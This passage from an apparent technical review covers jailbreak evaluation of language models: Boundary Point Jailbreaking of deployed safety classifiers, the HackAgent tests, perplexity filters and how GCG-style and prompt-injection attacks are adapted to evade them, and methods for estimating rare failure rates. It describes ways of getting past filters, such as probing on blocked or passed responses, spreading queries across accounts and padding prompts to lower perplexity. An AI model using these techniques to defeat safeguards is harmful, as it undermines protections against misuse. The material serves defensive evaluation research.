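Whether a threefold increase matters depends on what each query costs the attacker. If queries are cheap and nobody is watching, the attacker simply keeps going. Monitoring changes this. Suppose the developer also has a 1 in 1,000 chance per query of noticing the attacker and shutting them out permanently. The attacker then beats the filter before being caught with probability

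p / (p + c)

where c is the chance of being caught per query. This is 50% for filter A and 25% for filter B. Without monitoring, the attacker would eventually beat both.

Rankings by query count depend on the attacker, so testers need to use the same version of Anvil for every filter they compare. They also need to report each filter's false positive rate. The query count measures only how hard it is to find a jailbreak. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can use it to ask many other questions without repeating the search.

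### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), UK AISI's automated attack on deployed filters, shows how cheap queries can be. It improves a jailbreak by trial and error, based on whether the filter blocks or passes each attempt. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports November 2025 attacks on two deployed filters for biological misuse: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's input filter on GPT-5.

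| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used to develop the jailbreak | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the replies contained, on questions the attack had not used during its search. Simple follow-up prompting raised Claude's average to 68%. These averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a typical query. They also can't show which company's filter was stronger, because the two tests used different questions.

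Davies and colleagues also attacked a much simpler filter, made by giving written instructions to OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano model. BPJ beat it in about 25,000 to 30,000 queries, less than a twentieth of what it needed against Anthropic's filters. The harmful requests also differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much harder a strong filter can be to beat.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic call BPJ the strongest jailbreak so far against deployed classifiers, and found that it carried almost no jailbreak tax.

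The $330 covers only the queries. Inventing BPJ took months, and according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. BPJ attacks only the filter, so the team used a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals. For comparison, HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 drew more than 300,000 chat interactions and paid $55,000 in rewards.

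BPJ's main weakness is that it triggers many flags. Even if the filter flagged only one query in ten, 660,000 queries would produce 66,000 flags. An attacker who spread the queries evenly over 1,000 accounts would still get 66 flags on each. UK AISI ran the attack from accounts the companies had exempted from bans, and Davies and colleagues say an ordinary account would probably have been banned.

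They therefore recommend monitoring traffic in batches, to detect suspicious patterns across many requests, together with layered defences that don't depend on a single filter. They think that defences which examine one exchange at a time are unlikely to stop BPJ completely, although some may slow it down. Anthropic reproduced the attack, and its early tests suggested three such measures:

- using probes, which may be harder to fool than filters that read text
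- training filters on successful BPJ attacks, so that they recognise new ones
- choosing at random between two similar filters for each request, even if BPJ can beat either one alone

UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both have since developed specific defences against it.

### HackAgent and three Anthropic models

Outsiders can also test these models with public tools. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using HackAgent, an open-source testing program from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The attacker models were open-weight Qwen models with their refusals removed, and they had access only to the targets' replies. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cyberattacks. A reply counted as a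 jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Persuasion (one rewording, with no feedback) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The fixed disguises almost never worked, despite nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Attacks that used feedback did much better, though the PAIR figures cover only some of the requests.

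Fable 5.1, the newest model, was less robust than Fable 5 under both attacks that Franco ran on all three models, and much less robust under persuasion. Franco had switched to a newer attacker model before testing Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference. The switch probably doesn't explain all of it, because TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from about 10% to 5% after the switch.

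Fable 5's low TAP score partly reflects its many empty replies. Across the TAP and persuasion tests, it gave a non-empty reply to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Counting only the attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply prevents harmful output as well as a refusal does, but the adjusted figures suggest that Fable 5 was about as easy to break with TAP as Opus 4.8 when it did answer. Persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5, at 0.7% of answered attempts compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

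The choice of judges changed the results considerably. The first version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), published in June, counted an attack as successful if two of three judges agreed. By that rule, the strongest attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. Franco later found that one of the judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the replies it received, so an attack needed only one other vote. Under the new panel, Fable 5.1 is the least robust of the three models if at least three judges must agree, but Opus 4.8 is the least robust if one or two are enough. Nobody has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand.

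Just over half of TAP's successes against each Fable model came in its first round, and Franco concludes that further rounds bring diminishing returns. But the search stopped after three rounds, so the results don't show what a persistent attacker would achieve. Anvil often needed thousands of messages to get a protected model to complete a cybersecurity task. Franco's success rates are better read as estimates of what a brief attack that uses few resources can do. They also cover many kinds of harm that strict filters don't target, and Franco did not model other defences that a commercial service may add, such as output filters and account monitoring.

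### What people find that automation misses

Anvil beat the bounty participants on severity, but the participants used a wider range of strategies. Anthropic sampled attacks from both sides, had Claude describe them, and grouped the descriptions into 54 strategies. 智东西 reports that 30 strategies appeared in both samples, 18 only in the participants' and 6 only in Anvil's.

The strategies that only people used were generally weaker, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Anvil also averaged a higher score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, so it often carried out the same idea better. The low scores of the human-only strategies are therefore less reassuring than they look, because people may have carried some of them out poorly and Anvil might score higher with them.

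Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and seeing how many animals turn up in both. The same calculation gives a rough total for the strategies:

48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58

This would mean that both sides missed about four strategies. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes the two searches were independent. Both probably found the obvious strategies first, and Anvil's operators can give it ideas that people have already discovered. The counts also depend on which attacks Anthropic sampled and how finely Claude divided them into strategies, and a strategy missing from a sample may still have appeared elsewhere in the campaign.

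People also do work that these counts leave out. They invented BPJ and wrote the jailbreak it used against the model's own refusals. In the cybersecurity tests, the experts got around the protected model's limits by using a second model. Anthropic's rules didn't count this, but a real attacker might well do it. Government testers examined prototypes of Anthropic's safeguards before release, and Anthropic found that this deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries.

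A developer can combine human and automated attacks by giving Anvil the 18 strategies that only people used and running it against the current filters. If Anvil still fails with them, that would be much better evidence that the strategies are harmless than the low scores people achieved.

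## Measuring how natural an attack reads

Some automated attacks are strings of gibberish, while others read like messages a person might send. If a benchmark gives more weight to attacks that are likely to occur in real use, the simplest thing to measure is how probable an attack's text is. A language model can calculate this almost instantly, without any information about the attackers or their goals.

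### Perplexity

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)] / n)

Each p is the probability a language model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities, dividing 1 by the product, and taking the nth root gives the same answer.

Suppose a model gives the words of "the cat sat" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.001, which is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. If the last word is "therefore" instead, with a probability of 0.0005, the product falls to one in a million and the perplexity rises to 100.

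An odd word raises perplexity much less in a longer text, because the formula averages over every word. In a 30-word message, the same drop in one word's probability would raise perplexity by only 26%. One unusual word can therefore give a short prompt a very high perplexity, and a long prompt can have a low perplexity even if it contains a stretch of gibberish.

### Filters for gibberish

Soon after GCG appeared in 2023, researchers tried to use perplexity to block its suffixes. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were very short, and high scores were common for code, mathematics, misspelled English and other languages.

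GCG prompts are fairly long, because they add a suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length together, which greatly reduced false alarms. In their test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters on five open models, using each model's own probabilities to score how improbable the text was. One filter scored the whole prompt, and the other rejected a prompt if any chunk of ten tokens scored too high. They set the thresholds to let every plain AdvBench request pass, because the filters were meant to catch adversarial suffixes, not harmful requests. Both filters caught almost all the GCG attacks, but they also blocked 6% and 9% of harmless instructions.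 Jain and colleagues considered this too many and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of refusing them.

They also adapted GCG to the filters by adding perplexity to its loss, so the search would favour suffixes that were both effective and natural. The adapted attacks usually got past the whole-prompt filter. But when perplexity had enough weight in the loss for 20% of the attacks to pass the ten-token filter, the attacks were only about as effective as requests with no suffix. With the search methods of 2023, a filter of this kind seemed hard to beat even for an attacker who knew how it worked.

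### Attacks that score better than ordinary prompts

A year later, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) showed in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* how badly a whole-prompt filter could fail. They trained three open models never to write the word "purple", so a program could judge success just by checking whether the reply contained the word.

With a perplexity filter added, the defence stopped every unmodified GCG attack. Kim and colleagues then lowered each attack prompt's average perplexity by adding ordinary text. The defence stopped none of these adapted attacks on one model, 6.7% on another and 24.2% on the third. Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any ordinary prompt, so no perplexity threshold could have separated them.

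A filter that scores short stretches of text is less prone to this problem, because ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't change the suffix's score. *LatentBreak* (2025) found that suffix attacks produce a spike in perplexity that such a filter can detect, but prompts reworded throughout do not. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tries to detect fluent suffixes, including those from BEAST, by looking for a change in predictability partway through the prompt instead of a high score.

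Similar problems affect prompt injections and other attacks hidden in documents. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), malicious documents adapted to a perplexity filter had a perplexity of 14.4, lower than that of the average clean document. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied documents planted to spoil an assistant's answers. On a set of financial questions, the planted documents averaged a perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the genuine ones. A filter that rejected documents with high perplexity missed every planted document, and a filter that rejected those with low perplexity would have removed some of the most reliable genuine ones.

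### A limit based on pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues wanted a limit on unnatural text that would be the same for every target. Language models don't provide one, because each assigns its own probabilities. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), 90% of the same 5,000 harmless chat requests scored below 245 with Mistral-7B and below 536 with Qwen2.5-7B. Explaining why a neural network assigns a particular phrase a low probability is also hard.

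Boreiko and colleagues instead counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of token b after token a is then roughly

p(b | a) = (times b follows a) / (times a occurs)

with a small allowance for pairs that never occur, which would otherwise have a probability of zero. This two-token (bigram) model ignores grammar and meaning, but it does not depend on the target, and anyone can look up which pairs gave a prompt a high score.

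The filter calculates the perplexity of every eight-token window in the prompt. It rejects the prompt if any window scores above 38,276, a threshold that passes 99.9% of ordinary text.

That threshold is very high. A model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would give any text a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the threshold. If four of the eight tokens in a window each had a probability of 1 in 100, the other four could each have a probability as low as 1 in 14 million. The threshold has to be this high because it applies to the least predictable eight-token window in a prompt, and ordinary prompts contain names, abbreviations and fragments of code that a model of token pairs predicts very badly.

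Boreiko and colleagues compared five attacks on ten open models and also ran versions of these attacks adapted to stay within the limit. The table shows the average share of behaviours on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Without the limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

When the attacks were adapted to the limit, the results barely changed and the attacks ranked in the same order. Without adaptation, the success rates of PRS and GCG fell to about zero under the limit, so a static test would have made the filter look much more effective than it was.

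### Why unnatural attacks still beat fluent ones

The adapted attacks were still unnatural. The median score for adapted PRS prompts was 36,045, just under the limit, so their strangest stretches were about as improbable as the filter allowed. Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks rely on rare pairs of tokens. Some never occur in the trillion tokens, and others occur mainly in unusual sources such as code or Reddit posts.

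Even a much stricter limit, one that ruled out 99% of Llama 2's vocabulary at every position, would leave an attacker adding 20 tokens about 10^50 strings to choose from. PRS and GCG can search these strings efficiently using the target's probabilities, which PAIR doesn't see. The limit did not hurt PAIR because its prompts already passed the filter, but their fluency did not make them any more persuasive.

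BEAST also searches over tokens, yet it had the lowest success rate in the table. Its restriction to likely tokens may exclude many of the most effective suffixes. If so, the restriction lowered BEAST's success rate while making its suffixes more natural than this filter required.

The comparison does not show that fluent attacks are weak in general, because PRS owes part of its success to its hand-written template and PAIR is an early method. Newer methods combine search with fluent text. Several use diffusion language models, which can fill in words in any order instead of writing from left to right. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports attacks with about the same perplexity as ordinary chat prompts. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, the attack prompts had average scores of 44 to 105 on four target models, below the thresholds of 245 to 536 that would let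 90% of harmless requests through.

How natural a prompt reads is also a poor guide to whether it will work. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) compared the perplexity of attack prompts and replies with a judge's scores. High-perplexity replies were usually incoherent and rarely harmful, but high-perplexity prompts could still succeed if the reply was fluent.

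### Improbable text that people often write

A measure of plausibility should give good scores to the kinds of text users actually send. Perplexity gives poor scores to many ordinary messages. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example using GPT-2.

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
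| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

One extra letter, which most readers would hardly notice, raises perplexity far more than reversing the sentence's meaning does. It also pushes the sentence past the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas when they used perplexity alone. The Best-of-N attack produces text with many such errors, so it would look implausible if judged by perplexity. Yet anyone can misspell a request and send it again, without the program, graphics processor and model weights that GCG requires.

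The two-token filter has a similar problem with languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated queries, the filter rejected 68.7% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, but none of the Chinese ones. Millions of people write to chatbots in Finnish and German, so these rejections reflect the text the filter was built from more than what users are likely to send. A benchmark that counted only attacks that pass the filter would ignore many in Finnish, even though refusal training is known to be weak in languages with little training data.

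### Probable text that nobody would write

Perplexity can also rate unnatural text as natural. It measures how well each token follows from the ones before it, so a text can score well even if nobody would have a reason to write it. A fluent letter asking a group of owls for a mortgage has a low perplexity once the first sentence has established the scene. Repetition lowers the score too. Some of the prompts that Alon and Kamfonas collected still ended in the row of 20 exclamation marks from which GCG starts its search, and these all scored below 18, lower than much ordinary prose.

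Perplexity also doesn't reveal intent, because it measures how probable a text is and not what it means. "Explain how to make toxic substance S" is a fluent English sentence, and a filter strict enough to reject it would also reject most harmless questions. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this weakness on six open models with 100 jailbreaks, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. A perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 trials, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. None of the prompts had been designed to get past the filter.

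The probability of a text can also be very different from the probability that an attacker will use it. A GCG suffix is extremely unlikely as English, but once someone publishes one that works, thousands of people can paste it into a chatbot. An equally effective attack in fluent prose may never leave a researcher's computer. How often an attack occurs depends not only on its wording but also on who knows about it, how much money or effort it takes, and what it achieves.

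### What a naturalness limit can be used for

Perplexity separates the most extreme gibberish from ordinary text. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) found a clear perplexity gap between natural prompts and sequences of meaningless tokens, even wider than the gap for suffix attacks. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), a perplexity filter set to block 1% of 735 real user prompts caught every random-looking attack and about two-thirds of the attacks that a diffusion model had made more readable. A filter that takes little compute can therefore force attackers to do more work, and defenders can check the prompts it flags more closely.

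A shared limit also helps researchers compare attacks. Boreiko and colleagues argue that perplexity is already a "de facto constraint", since some defences filter out high-perplexity text and many attacks try to keep perplexity low. Under a shared limit, no attack can score higher by using strings that a simple filter would block, and every attack has to adapt to the same defence. Jain and colleagues had argued that researchers should limit computation instead, because people don't check the inputs to a language model and an attacker therefore gains little by making an attack look normal. Boreiko and colleagues limit how unnatural the text can be and also record computation.

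The threshold for counting a prompt as natural varies widely between papers. For example, *One Leak Away* (2025) treats any prompt that scores below 150 under Llama 2 as natural. Several papers from 2026 still take their probabilities from a language model.

| Source | Where the probabilities come from | Threshold | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon and Kamfonas | GPT-2 | About 1,000 | Best separated attacks from ordinary prompts |
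| *One Leak Away* | Llama 2 (7B) | 150 | A fixed reference value |
| *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* | The target model | 245 to 536 | Passes 90% of harmless requests |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Counts of token pairs | 38,276 | Passes 99.9% of ordinary text |

The thresholds can't be compared directly because different models give the same text different scores. The share of ordinary text that a threshold rejects is easier to compare, provided the sample resembles what users send. Testers should therefore report that share, separately for each language and for code, along with attack success rates with and without the threshold.

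Perplexity is still not a good plausibility weight. A fixed limit gives full weight to every attack that passes and none to the rest, so an adapted PRS prompt with a score of 36,045 would count as much as a plain English question. A sliding scale would distinguish between those two, but it would give the most weight to repetitive text and less weight to a misspelled request than to a correctly spelled one.

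## Estimating how often a failure would occur in use

The deployment failure rate is the probability that a system fails on an input it receives in real use. It depends on what people send as well as on how the system responds:

F = p(x₁) × f(x₁) + p(x₂) × f(x₂) + …

Here p(x) is the share of real inputs that are exactly x, and f(x) is the probability that the system, including its filters, fails on x. A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so f(x) often lies between 0 and 1.

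An attack success rate measures how often a tester's chosen inputs cause a failure (f), but not how often such inputs occur in use (p). A jailbreak that works 90% of the time but appears in only one request in a billion causes an average of 0.9 failures per billion requests. A type of ordinary question that makes up one request in 1,000 and leads to a failure 1% of the time causes 10,000 failures per billion.

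### Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

If F is one in a million, a tester who sends 10,000 inputs drawn from real traffic has a 99% chance of seeing no failure at all:

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

The same system would fail about ten times in 10 million queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

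If a failure occurs about once in a million inputs, a tester would need about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 100 million to estimate the rate to within 20%. In a test that large, the judge's false alarms would probably far outnumber the 100 or so real failures.

A failure can be rare because few people send the input that causes it, or because the model seldom gives a bad reply to a common input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare replies by sending five open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak. They first collected one reply to each request, with the model always using the most likely next word, and then 10,000 replies with some randomness.

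| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A classifier judged the replies, and its false alarms over 10,000 tries may account for some of the increase. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rare, at least for that model.

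Small differences in wording can also change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to the original wording about once in a million tries, but to the worst rewording 19% of the time. Knowing which topics users ask about is therefore not enough to estimate F.

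### Reweighting what an attack generator finds

Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for estimating rare events. The tester draws inputs from a source that often causes failures, such as an attack generator, and then corrects for how much more often the generator produces them than real users do. If q(x) is the probability that the generator produces x, each find gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

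The tester adds up the weights of the draws on which the system failed and divides by the total number of draws. Over many repetitions, the average result approaches F, as long as the generator can produce every input that causes failures in use.

In this invented example, a system always fails on three inputs and never on any other, and F is 1 per million.

| Failing input | Share of real traffic | Share of generator's output | Weight |
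|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 per million | 20% | 0.0000005 |
| B | 0.5 per million | 10% | 0.000005 |
| C | 0.4 per million | 0.001% | 0.04 |

In 1,000 draws, the generator produces A about 200 times and B about 100 times, but has only a 1% chance of producing C. Without C, the estimate is

(200 × 0.0000005 + 100 × 0.000005) / 1,000 = 0.6 per million

If C appears once, its weight is 67 times the combined weight of the other 300, and the estimate rises to about 41 per million. The average over many runs is correct, but in about 99 runs out of 100 the estimate is too low, and in the remaining run it is far too high.

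A common check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. When C appears, the 301 finds have an effective size of about 1, a clear warning. Without C, the effective size is 141 and nothing looks wrong, because the check can detect a huge weight only after the generator has found the input with that weight.

Long texts make the problem worse. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain that the weight of a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences accumulate. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 190 million. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates a general result by Chatterjee and Diaconis, that the tester needs roughly e^D draws. D is the average, over failures as they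 occur in use, of

log(probability among real failures / probability under the generator)

If each token adds 0.1 to D, texts of 100 tokens need about 22,000 draws and texts of 200 tokens need about 485 million.

The method works best when the tester can calculate both probabilities. Angell and colleagues hold the request fixed and estimate how often the model's replies to it are harmful. Here p is the probability of a particular reply, which the tester can calculate from the model's weights. Their generator is the same model with its internal activity shifted towards harmful replies. To keep the importance weights small, they blend the original model's probabilities into the generator's and can return to the original model after the first few tokens. With an equal blend and a return after ten tokens, for example, no importance weight could exceed 2^10, or 1,024. Their estimates matched those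 from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the generator, a copy of the model with altered weights. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates on GPT-2 fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. Each estimate used only 128 samples after training. But both models tested were small, and many of the events were simple, such as certain tokens appearing in the text.

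Fewer methods deal with rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) note that any red-teaming method can be adapted for importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights, and they did this with GCG. They estimated how often models of one, two and four layers would predict a chosen token when given random strings from eight simple distributions. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. With about 65,000 runs of the model, importance sampling clearly beat ordinary sampling.

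Wu and Hilton defined the distribution of strings themselves, so they knew p exactly. To use PAIR this way, a tester would have to calculate the probability of reaching a prompt through every possible chain of revisions. They would also need to know how often real users send that prompt, which is harder because a long attack may never appear twice in the same form.

One response is to choose a distribution and report the failure rate under it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from random numbers with the help of a separate model's vocabulary. They then search in stages, keeping the most extreme fraction of prompts at each stage and exploring near them. If each of three stages keeps 10%, and 20% of the final prompts cause the failure, the estimated rate is

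0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

This method needs only the target's replies. It worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries, for failures in which the model writes far too much. However, the estimates changed substantially when the prompts came from another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how common the failures are in deployment. They describe an OpenAI method, Deployment Simulation, that comes closer by testing models in conversations like those in real use, but it can't measure very rare failures precisely.

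Importance sampling also depends on finding failures. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. They tried a similar idea on language models, fitting a distribution to the models' internal values and estimating its extremes. This beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

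### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk of a large deployment from a small test in which the system may never have failed. They first measure each query's elicitation probability, f(x) above. If the highest value among 1,000 queries is one in 10,000, about one query in 1,000 is at least that risky. They then estimate how much riskier the worst query in 100,000 would be.

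They convert each elicitation probability f into a score:

ψ = −log(−log f)

For many distributions, the share of queries that score above ψ follows a simple rule when ψ is high:

log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the invented example below.

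| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Base-10 logarithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | −2.67 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | −1.78 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000 queries, and to predict whether any of up to 500,000 queries would produce the harmful output. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were.

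The average error for the worst query was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Low forecasts are the more dangerous mistake because a developer may rely on them when deciding to release the model.

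To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. A smaller test looked for a key word anywhere in the reply. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

The most important assumption is that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Jones and colleagues don't study what happens when the two distributions differ, and they tested only attackers who don't adapt to the model. Their forecasts estimate how risk grows when people send more queries of the same kind, but don't predict which kinds people will send.

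*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from a less safe version of the same model. It blends the two models' predictions in different proportions, measures the compliance rate of the blends that comply often, and extends the trend to the safer model. On Qwen3 4B, this needed about a thirtieth as many replies as ordinary sampling. The method makes f easier to measure for a given request, but p still has to be estimated another way.

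### Searching among realistic prompts

Some researchers restrict the search to prompts that could plausibly occur and don't try to estimate p. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, adapted a method that engineers use to find likely failures of self-driving cars. They trained an attacker to continue ordinary Reddit conversations in ways that would lead a target model to write something unsafe. The attacker's reward was

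R = α × h(reply) + ζ × h(attack and reply) + γ × log p(attack) / length

Here h is a safety classifier's harm score, and p(attack) is the probability that the target model assigns to the attacker's text. The last term rewards low perplexity, and a larger γ gives that term more weight. The table shows results against Llama 3.1 (8B).

| Source of the attacks | Unsafe replies | Typical perplexity of the attacks |
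|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 39 |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts known to provoke toxic text | 7.4% | 34 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 5.7% | 83 |
| Attacks written by people | 3.0% | 72 |
| Ordinary text from an untrained attacker | 2.6% | 21 |

ASTPrompter caused far more failures than the other methods, with text nearly as predictable as the fine-tuned model's. But the same classifier was used to train the attacker and score the results. The targets had 1 to 8 billion parameters and had not gone through the later training that teaches chat models to refuse. The 39% is a trained attacker's success rate, not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations would go wrong, because users may not send the text that Llama would probably write.

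Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed a propensity bound, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies to a prompt meet a written description. The bound uses a helper model that gives the described kind of reply more readily than the target does. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the formula, whose average over the helper's replies y to a prompt x is the bound:

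λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

S measures how well the reply fits the description, λ sets how much that counts, and p and q are the probabilities that the target and the helper, respectively, give the reply. The last two terms are the logarithm of an importance weight. The average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so the result is a lower bound. Taking logarithms also stops a few huge weights from dominating the result.

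Suppose a target model has two possible replies that encourage self-harm, with probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 990. Each reply's weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the helper. If the helper writes each reply half the time, the weights are 0.002 and 0.00002, and averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives a lower bound of 1 in 5,000. If the helper writes only the first reply, the lower bound is 1 in 1,000. Both bounds are correct, but a better helper gives one closer to the total.

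Transluce used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it tested Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and the agents found some ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. Users could therefore encounter this failure without trying to cause it. The bound applies to the replies to a given prompt, so it doesn't measure how many users will send that prompt.

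Searching for categories of prompts makes a failure rate easier to estimate. Anthropic argues that automated prompt searches tend to find specific queries that nobody is likely to send in exactly that form. Its alternative, abstractive red-teaming, searches for descriptions of large groups of queries that often cause failures. A developer can count how much real traffic fits such a description, even if no exact query recurs. If one conversation in 50,000 belongs to a category and the model fails in 5% of those conversations, the category adds one failure per million conversations.

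*BLOOM-WILT* elicits rare behaviours in multi-turn conversations while keeping the target's replies about as probable as those from an ordinary automated audit. It outperformed that audit in 30 of 32 model-behaviour combinations and changed the models' safety rankings.

### Evidence on real attackers

To estimate p for deliberate attacks, a tester needs to know what attackers do. Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks shared online, and the WildTeaming project extracted tactics from logs of real chatbot conversations. Such collections are useful lists of what people have tried, but they are a poor guide to frequency because a prompt that appears once in a collection may have had one user or 100,000.

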